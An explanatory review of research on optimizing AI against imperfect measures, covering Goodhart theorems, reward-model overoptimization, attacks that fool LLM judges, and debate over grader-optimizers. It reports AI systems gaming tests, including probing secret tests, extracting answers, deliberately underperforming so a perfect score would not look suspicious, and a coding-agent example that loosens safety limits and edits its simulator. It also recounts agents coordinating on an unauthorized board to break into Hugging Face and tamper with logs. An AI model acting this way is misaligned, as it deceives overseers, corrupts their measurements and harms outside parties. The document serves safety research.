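Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also state a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, under which optimization makes true value arbitrarily low. It requires that, ignoring the features' minimum values, the feasible states above any given level of true value form a bounded region. Continually trading one feature for another must then eventually bring true value below that level.

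Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to show that optimization does harm. Compactness implies only that optimization would do harm if some omitted feature could fall far enough. The example satisfies Compactness, but the world that starts with 2 of each feature still ends up better off, because beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the same optimizer would lower the total to about −5.7.

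He also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. If we rescale the true value in the example to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states are better than others, Compactness fails but the optimizer still sacrifices all the beauty.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, optimizing the measure must eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition holds in the world that starts with 3 of each feature but not in the one that starts with 2 of each.

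Actual Balance is easier to accept, since it needs only a ranking of states and allows a limit on how bad things can get. It also assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Someone who already knows that losing a feature would be worse than the status quo learns from the theorem only that the optimizer will remove the feature. The model doesn't show whether a real measure omits anything that important, which is what matters in practice.

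The optimizer in this model doesn't need to understand its measure. The theorem assumes only that the optimizer eventually reaches the highest possible score, by whatever path, so it doesn't determine how soon the harm begins.

### How much information would a safe objective need?

If measures fail because they omit things, designers could try to put more information into them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a minimum amount in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for objectives that designers fix in advance and that score outcomes rather than actions. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected U.

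The paper calls performance catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of a policy that contains no information about the environment or the goal. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the value that results when a highly capable agent maximizes an arbitrary objective. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something that has no value to anyone.

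Its practical example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. This raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that took random actions would be unlikely to get even one software change accepted.

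The first theorem also depends on attainability, which is the highest probability with which an agent that knew its environment could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If a is the highest attainability of any outcome, s is the safety threshold and b is a baseline for arbitrary objectives, then a safe objective requires

$$I(V; U) \ge \frac{1}{a} \times \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(s)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\big)$$

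I(V; U) is the information, in bits, that the measure contains about the goal. Designers who send the agent a k-bit dataset can convey at most k bits. Bern(s) represents a coin that lands heads with probability s. The baseline b is the average true value from maximizing the best arbitrary objective, plus half of its standard deviation.

A simplified version shows where the two factors come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and outcomes fall at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so the designers need a safe outcome to score highest in most groups. The KL term is the information needed to arrange this for one group, and 1/a is the number of groups. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that lists many safe outcomes in case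 the first ones are impossible.

With a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the KL term is 2.33 bits and the total is about 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a plain-text file of some 50,000 words. Text is repetitive and much of it may be irrelevant to the goal, so a real dataset would have to be larger. If designers supplied only choices between pairs of outcomes, they would need at least 2.3 million of them, because each conveys at most one bit. Neither amount is prohibitive, so with these numbers the theorem doesn't show that a safe objective is out of reach. However, supplying that much information wouldn't guarantee safety, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

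The result is much more sensitive to attainability than to the baseline:

| Baseline (b) | Highest attainability (a) | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits (0.29 megabytes) |
| One in a billion | One in a million | 14 million bits (1.7 megabytes) |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits (290 gigabytes) |

Marklund and colleagues consider far larger quantities. In the coding example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. With a safety threshold of 0.5, the KL term alone would reach one terabyte only if the baseline were about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

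The length of a record is also a poor guide to the KL term, which reflects the information needed to find some safe outcome. This can be much less than the information needed to write one out in full, because logs that differ only in harmless details may all be safe, and designers have no reason to specify which one they want.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad would not help predict whether another is. Real preferences are not independent in this way, and a short rule against blackouts covers an enormous number of possible records.

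The second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, but *a* now refers to the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell. If an agent could reach some cell with probability one half, the minimum in the numerical example would fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than five.

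Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalization helps this much. They consider an environment without randomness and assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the minimum doesn't change.

At the opposite extreme, suppose that each outcome in a cell has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. A cell with a million outcomes then has a 63% chance of containing at least one that the agent can reach. With ten million outcomes, the chance is over 99.99%, and the minimum falls to about 2.3 bits. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes. An agent may be unable to produce one exact sequence of server logs but able to produce many others in which the grid works equally well. If so, attainability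 is much higher for cells than for single outcomes, and the minimum is much lower.

The theorems assume an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy under U, and a third theorem in the paper shows that less capable agents can do better. The agent doesn't need to know how its designers built U or where U departs from V, because maximizing U is enough to lead it to the departures. In a large environment, however, the agent would probably need to predict how U scores outcomes it has never tried, as an anticipating optimizer does.

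## What happens when AI systems are optimized against learned measures?

Theorems can show what follows if a measure has serious flaws, but it takes experiments to find out whether the measures in use have such flaws and whether optimization finds them. In most experiments, the optimizer searches without understanding the measure, and researchers track how well the goal is met as the score rises. In others, people use their knowledge of the measure to design outputs that score well without deserving to. More recent evidence comes from AI systems that reason about how they are scored.

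### Blind pressure on a reward model

Collecting enough human judgements of V for such experiments is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), defined V. It supplied the 90,000 comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

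The gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two simple curves describe the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score first improves, and β how quickly further optimization erodes the gain, with different values for each method. Best-of-N sampling peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses the whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

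Best-of-N sampling covers this distance slowly, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. If the peak came at a KL divergence of 4, about 150 samples would reach it, but losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, but 24 million samples is far more than they tested.

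They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, since normally distributed noise alone would not have caused it. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

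Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. The language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If larger models were better at working out what a reward model overrates, the gap should have grown. Gao and colleagues thought that none of their models was capable enough for adversarial strategies, and they warn that the fitted curves may break down for systems that are. Their results are therefore evidence only about blind search.

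Their comparison of the two methods shows a weakness of KL divergence as a measure of optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning reached a given gold score at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling did, but it peaked at a higher gold score when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either score, while small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL divergence. An anticipating optimizer would look for these targeted changes.

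Gao and colleagues also calculate how much developers would gain by replacing the reward model during training. Suppose developers divide training into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by βd log k. Fresh comparisons help because they include outputs that earlier stages have made common. Gao and colleagues extrapolated this result from their curves and did not run the experiment.

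The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between the model's scores and what people want. It also doesn't test whether human labellers reward answers that only look right.

### Later results on the shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For every proxy they found the number of samples N that gave the highest gold score. If M is the number of comparisons, the gain at this peak followed

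$$\text{peak gain} \approx a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for a formula using log M and only 57.1% for a straight line in M. The choice between the first two matters little in practice because both imply steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by about 1.02. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The pattern persisted when the researchers added realistic noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

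Their theory explains the result as a limit on selection. It treats the gold values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from the base policy, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt, then

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit, K, is how far the policy can move. A policy with budget K can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K random answers, and the best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The second limit comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and a policy can do no better than pick the best of these. Increasing K beyond log(1 + 2pM) therefore brings no further gain, and ten times as much data raises this threshold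 by only about 2.3.

The bound limits how much optimization can help but not how much it can hurt. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas developers train reward models to generalize. The experiment used new prompts, so its proxies must have generalized to some extent, but the predicted pattern still appeared.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also examines policy size, using reward models that produce their judgements as text. It compares 16 combinations of model sizes and training methods, and finds higher gold ratings with larger policies and with larger judges. The ratings are for the best checkpoints and don't measure how far proxy and gold scores diverge afterwards, so they don't directly test Gao and colleagues' finding. The paper also notes that the same learned judge selected the checkpoints and that the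 figures don't estimate variation between repeated runs.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimizing against an imperfect measure may make the true score improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The simplest harmless case is a measure that overrates every output by the same amount. Selecting by it never makes the result worse, because it still puts the outputs in the right order. A measure that ranks the wrong output first can have the same average error, so average error can't distinguish the two.

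The same paper reports a case in which the optimization changed only a system's prompt, not the model. One change to the prompt raised the measured agreement between the system's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The gain came from imitating the wording of the references, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

When a measure's flaws are common, blind optimization can quickly do a lot of damage. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. Before training, its flawed checker accepted 69.5% of a model's test answers, although only 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of training on a total of 320 sampled answers, the checker accepted 99.4% of test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. All five repetitions showed the same changes. With a different starting model,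 correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

More than half of the accepted answers were wrong before training began, so these flaws were far more common than one in a million. Every round gave the algorithm examples of them to reinforce, so it didn't need to anticipate the checker. A developer would have seen the danger by measuring the average error at the start. The argument about anticipating optimizers concerns measures whose average error is low.

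### Answers designed to fool a judge

Researchers have directly attacked language models used as measures, much as they have trained attackers against strong Go programs. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" on three benchmarks that use a language model to judge answers. The null model gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. It achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

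These were top-ranked results, so the constant reply did as well as or better than real models that tried to answer. One premise of the argument for worst-case failure, that some flaw outscores everything good, was at least close to true for these judges. Unlike in the experiments with gold reward models, there was no early phase in which the answers got better. Researchers who understood the judges went straight to an output with a very high U and a V of about zero.

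Benchmark designers had already added corrections for length and style to prevent gaming, but these did not stop the null model. This fits the claim that repairing known flaws gives little protection against someone who can look for others. However, the researchers targeted the judge themselves, and the null model had no representation of the judge or of anything else. The paper describes its experiments as mainly a proof of concept and adds that an adversary could use language models to write cheating answers that are harder to notice.

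*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave ten answers with almost no content to models that judge whether an answer is correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted some of them up to 35% of the time. Specialized reward models generally accepted them less often but still made mistakes. The paper also presents judges built to resist these answers, which accepted them close to 0% of the time.

That last result shows that developers can remove a known flaw almost completely. But it is an error rate on a fixed list of ten answers, so it is weak evidence of what someone would find after studying the hardened judge. Reinforcement learning may find flaws as common as GPT-4o's without a deliberate search, if a model occasionally produces an empty answer during training.

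### AI systems that cheat on tests

In the judge studies people did the aiming, but AI systems can now exploit a scorer without human help. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes half of the time. METR's estimate depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated:

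| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range where the tests are reliable |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. It considers none of the three estimates robust.

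An automatic scorer that accepted every pass as genuine would produce the last row of the table, so the difference between that row and the first roughly shows how far U and V have diverged on these tasks. After discarding the cheating attempts, METR had no data for several of the long tasks, because it had detected cheating in every attempt at them.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern in five models playing text-based games with deliberate loopholes. For most models and games, hacking was more frequent when the game was harder. This fits the argument, because an output that exploits a flaw only has to outscore the best honest output the optimizer can reach, and on a hard task those honest outputs score poorly. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. When the models kept a memory from one game to the next, a model that had started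 hacking tended to continue.

METR cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. Its figures include only the cheating it detected, and detection is also a measure. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, which METR says did not change its conclusions.

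A system can cheat on a test without anticipating its measure. It may repeat a trick that earlier training rewarded, without representing the scorer. Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels by what the system exploits. At the first level, it exploits surface features such as length or flattery, and at the second, it uses reasoning that only looks sound. At the third, it exploits the judge's own biases, and at the fourth, it tampers with the tests, tools or logs that the judge uses to see the work. Wang and colleagues expect systems to move up these levels as they become more capable. But the level alone doesn't show how the system found the exploit, since a coding agent could also come to edit its tests through trial and error.

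### Systems that reason about their scoring

Better evidence of anticipation comes from what models write while they work. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. According to the version on OpenAI's alignment site, metagaming increased during reinforcement learning meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and newer models. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

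A model that reasons more about its scorer does not necessarily exploit it more, and may use that reasoning to do the task better. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement from the researchers that successful reward hacking stayed very low over the same stretch of training. They also say that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm."

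A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record, because the model can act on a representation of the scorer without mentioning it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) therefore tested whether changing what a model believes about its grader (any automated process that scores its outputs) changes what it does. They define "reward-seeking" as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

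A model that pursues a high grade and a model that does what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The documents describe only what is rewarded, so neither copy can learn how to respond by imitating other AI systems in them.

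The documents had to set the grader's preference against someone else's. In early trials they gave only one party's preference, and models inferred that others wanted the same thing. A model that changed its behaviour might then have been trying to please its users rather than the grader.

The researchers applied the method to an early and a late checkpoint, which are saved versions of a model, from a training run of o3 without safety training. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to finish the task. The table shows how often the models broke their promise:

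| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same rate in the 87% condition as it had before reading any documents. In the other condition, documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped it from doing so. The early checkpoint became more honest in both conditions, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap between the conditions was also small early in training and large later.

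Højmark and colleagues repeated the exercise with three trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

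Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that others had trained to exploit its tests shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

The researchers partly checked the method against known answers by training models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, then testing whether it identified the right one. It did for the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training of that model, which is plausible but leaves some doubt about small gaps, though the 78-point difference at the late checkpoint is a large one.

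The paper also collects examples from other developers. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." Such a model represents at least two measures, the scorer and the person who might review the score, and chooses an output that satisfies both. Anthropic also monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

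### An attack aimed at understanding a scorer

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that agents coordinated it through a shared message board nobody had authorized. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate.

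Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days researching how to make the scorer accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an outside account of the report, there were more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. It says the investigators reconstructed the motive as a wish to understand how the scorer worked.

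If that reconstruction is right, the agents were trying to build a model of U. They also expanded the set of outcomes they could reach. The test's designers had intended each agent to stay isolated, and a worst-case error calculated for isolated agents would not have included an attack on another company.

The incident fits indifference better than hostility. Hugging Face seems to have been useful to the agents as a source of information about the scorer, and an optimizer aimed at the worst possible outcome would have had no particular reason to find out how ExploitGym awarded points.

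The agents' motive is somewhat uncertain because, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined had been spoofed, so the record of the agents' reasoning is not fully reliable. The figure of 700 agents out of 1,200 also can't be used to estimate how often AI systems attack their scorers. The agents were sharing ideas, so their decisions were not independent, and a single idea on the board could have led hundreds of them to attack. An estimate would need many separate evaluations, including all those in which no attack occurred.

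### Separating anticipation from everything else

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether anticipation does more damage than blind search. Such a test would use one measure and one AI system and vary only the system's ability to model the measure. For example, one group of agents might receive a description of how the scorer works, while another saw only its scores. Researchers would then compare the true quality of the results after equal numbers of attempts.

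Comparing existing studies can't isolate the effect of an optimizer having a model of its scorer. The null model's scores diverged further from quality than those of Gao and colleagues' policies, but the two studies used different measures, tasks and ways of producing outputs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied difficulty, instructions and memory, none of which isolates this effect. Højmark and colleagues come closer, since their two copies of each checkpoint differ only in their documents. But the documents changed what the models believed about the grader, and both copies could still represent it. The early and late checkpoints differ in many other ways, including general ability, although the researchers tested several alternative explanations for the change between them and found none that accounted for it.

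Højmark and colleagues briefly mention an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5 that may be the closest to a direct test. Anthropic found a pattern in the network's internal activity that represents the grader. When researchers pushed the activity away from this pattern during tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model had been using its representation of the grader to earn some of its reward.

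Højmark and colleagues report only the fall in reward, so their result doesn't show whether the model had earned that reward by exploiting flaws in the measure. A representation of the grader may also help a model understand what the task requires. If the quality of the work stayed the same when the score fell, the lost reward must have come from flaws in the measure, whereas an equal fall in quality would mean that the model had been using its knowledge of the grader to do better work.

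## Would an agent look for the flaws in its own objective?

An AI system that cheats on a test exploits an external scorer, but an agent may also have an internal measure, a learned objective it uses to choose among plans. Training on imperfect data will probably leave flaws in that objective, so it matters whether the agent will look for them when it plans. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that it won't unless designers build it to pursue high evaluations for their own sake. His critics think the danger still arises in another form.

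### A planner that scores what it imagines

In a 2023 online discussion, a sceptic asked where the adversary would come from, since nobody intends to put one in an AI system. One participant answered that the agent's planning serves as the adversary, giving the example of an agent made of three neural networks. A world model predicts what would follow from each action, an action network suggests promising actions, and a value network scores the predicted situations. To decide, the agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions in the world model and explores the high-scoring ones further. It then takes the action with the highest expected score.

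Suppose the designers want diamonds, but the value network gives equal credit for "liemonds", the participant's name for fakes that are much cheaper to make. If D is the number of diamonds and L the number of liemonds, then

$$V = D, \qquad U = D + L$$

If the agent's resources would make either 100 diamonds or 10,000 liemonds, the liemond plan scores 100 times as high, and a competent search will select it. The agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. It has done very well by its own standard, and only the designers would call the plan an exploit.

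Correcting the agent during training might not stop it from looking for such plans. In the participant's account, human labels correct the value network but not the action network. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent stumbles on a flaw every 100 training steps and the labels take 50 steps to fix it. Training strengthens whatever thinking led to the exploit for those 50 steps, then stops strengthening it but never penalizes it. The habit of trying odd plans could then survive into deployment, where new situations expose new flaws. Designers could let bad outcomes penalize the action network too, but the participant expected this to make the agent explore less and to generalize no better than repairs to the value network.

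### Caring about diamonds or about the score

Turner calls an agent a grader-optimizer if its main or only goal is to maximize the output of some evaluation. He illustrates this with a story about a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work.

At first, both versions of the boy behave alike. But the boy who cares about ratings studies how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans a little higher if they bring her son near the teacher, so he spends more time near the teacher and less on his schoolwork. If he became far more intelligent, he might discover that drawing certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would get a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about hard work could discover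 the same trick but would have no use for it, because drawing the symbols isn't hard work.

A grader-optimizer can maximize a hypothetical evaluation. For example, an AI that maximizes how highly Albert Einstein would have rated its plans is a grader-optimizer, even though Einstein is dead and nobody can tamper with his judgement. But not every agent that evaluates plans is a grader-optimizer. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun is trying to have a good day rather than get a high rating.

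In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues that a grading procedure able to withstand an agent's search is unnecessary, extremely hard to find and unnatural to aim for. Elsewhere he points out that simple goals don't make such a procedure easier to find. A superintelligent agent that maximizes a grader's opinion of how well it plants flowers or plays tic-tac-toe can still look for ways to exploit the grader, because it can consider plans that go far beyond the task. Turner infers that the problem comes from having an agent maximize a grader's opinion, not from the complexity of human values. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against agents as intelligent as those it has to grade.

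### Why an agent might avoid fooling itself

Turner suggests training an AI by rewarding it when it collects diamonds, so that it comes to value diamonds themselves. He uses "value" to mean an influence on decisions, made up of many small learned rules. Someone who values candy might have thousands of these rules, such as reaching for candy when they see it or planning to get some when they're hungry. If a few of the rules disappeared, the person would still value candy. On this account, the agent uses its values to decide what to do in the world, and doesn't try to maximize the strength of the values themselves.

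An agent of this kind can also decide what to think about. Suppose it considers simulating a superintelligent AI that would persuade it that a useless plan would produce a huge number of diamonds. It can predict that the simulation would leave it convinced but without the diamonds, so it works on diamond synthesis instead. Charles Foster, who has defended Turner's position in several exchanges, applies the same reasoning to methods of planning. If an agent understands that generating every possible plan and choosing the one with the highest score would probably lead it to pick a plan that fools it, it has a reason to use a different method.

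This reasoning works only for mistakes that the agent would recognize as mistakes. In an example from the 2023 discussion, an agent wants a million dollars. It could alter its own mind to believe it had the money, but while planning, it would predict a future in which it held the belief but not the money, and it would reject the plan. It could also print counterfeit notes. If it values them as much as real ones, it can foresee exactly what will happen and still approve the plan. Liemonds are like the counterfeit notes, so an agent's wish not to be fooled won't stop it from making them.

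### What training gives an agent reason to seek

Foster argued that even an agent unable to tell liemonds from diamonds would have no particular reason to make liemonds. Training rewarded the agent for getting diamonds, which strengthened the kinds of thinking that lead to diamonds, such as finding a mine or improving a method of synthesis. Liemonds come from a different process, and training never rewarded the agent for thinking about it. The agent would accept a liemond if offered one, but it would not set out to find loopholes in its own concept of a diamond. If it asked jewellers or read books to learn how to get more diamonds, it would learn how to get diamonds rather than liemonds.

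He compared this to picking pictures of faces. Suppose you draw 10,000 images from a model that generates realistic faces and keep the five that a face detector scores highest. Foster expects all five to be faces. Some pattern of noise might score higher, but the generator almost never produces it. In the same way, an agent that chooses among plans of familiar kinds will rarely come across a plan that exploits a flaw.

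His opponent accepted the prediction about faces but drew a different lesson. Choosing one image from 10,000 takes about 13 bits of selection, because 2^13 is roughly 8,000. If n bits of selection are enough to get a misleading image from the generator, the method is safe only below n bits. A more capable agent may apply more selection, and nobody knows n for a real planner.

The opponent also doubted that an agent must have been rewarded for a strategy before it can think of it. An agent that can plan to open a printing shop can probably plan to print money. Similarly, people who value saving lives have only ever dealt with living bodies, yet some of them have reasoned from that value that freezing heads would save lives too, because computers might one day run the minds. They had never seen this succeed.

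Training can also pass the measure's flaws on to the agent. In actor-critic training, a form of reinforcement learning, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they are. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, its estimates will train the actor to favour blue ones, and an actor that later finds blue paint might use it on its diamonds. Foster replied that the actor doesn't use the critic when it chooses actions. The critic can affect the actor only through feedback it has already given, which doesn't cover situations that never came up.

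The two replies are compatible if we distinguish the flaws that training exposed from those it didn't. The critic's preference for blue affected its feedback whenever the agent found a blue diamond, so the actor could learn that preference. The critic's opinion of liemonds had no effect on feedback if the agent never made or considered one. Agents should therefore inherit the exposed flaws more readily. Capable agents may still find the other flaws by reasoning, but the discussion included no experiment on how often they would.

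Foster and his opponent did find a design to which the adversarial argument clearly applies. It assigns each possible future h the probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}}$$

The agent samples a future from this distribution and takes the corresponding action. T sets how strongly high scores dominate. With T = 0.1, a future that scores 10 is about 22,000 times as likely as one that scores 9, no matter how odd the first would look to a person. Foster agreed that U would need to withstand adversarial inputs here, but thinks that planning over all possible futures is unworkable in practice. His opponent thinks that efficient approximations exist for some kinds of world model, and sees no reason why an approximation would leave out the bad futures and keep the good ones.

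### The difficulty of instilling the right values

Rohin Shah accepts that an agent with good values would be safer than one that tries to trick its evaluator, but he asks how designers would instill those values. The mother in Turner's story might raise a son who values difult challenges, so he takes increasingly hard courses and his grades fall. Designers might reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, which led to diamonds in training but later leads it to fill the universe with quartz. An agent with these values has no evaluator to trick, but it still pursues the wrong thing with all of its ability.

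Turner agrees that an agent with bad values would be disastrous, but he denies that small errors in values are as dangerous as small errors in a grader. He imagines two people who are obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. Both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, whereas a superintelligent AI that maximized evaluations of diamonds would not. His example shows that some differences in values are harmless, but it doesn't show that the errors made in training will be harmless too, and the error in the quartz example is not.

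Foster argued that learned values require fewer things to go right. A grader-optimizer will make diamonds only if it aims at the grader's evaluations and the grader can't be exploited, whereas an agent with learned values only has to aim at diamonds. Shah replied that this comparison is misleading because both designs depend on judging an AI's plans accurately. Designers who misjudge plans during training will reward the wrong thinking and instil the wrong values, while designers who can judge plans accurately already have a good grader. He admitted that this argument is loose, since a judge who is right 80% of the time might be good enough to instil values, but a grader that a capable agent is trying to exploit might have to be right more than 99% of the time. Foster conceded that the advantage of learned values isn't obvious, though he still found them more promising.

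The choice of design may matter most in the possible gap between 80% and 99%. Designers who want to instil values have to reward the AI correctly in the situations that occur during training, until it is capable enough to protect its own values, which is closer to an average-case requirement. If the trained agent instead pursues high evaluations, the grader must be right about every plan the agent can think of, which is a worst-case requirement. Instilling values therefore requires less of the designers' judgement, but it also depends on how the agent generalizes from training to situations that nobody judged.

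Shah also thinks Turner makes graders look weaker than they need to be. A grader doesn't have to be perfect if the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject any plan that would make the agent much smarter without improving the grader to match.

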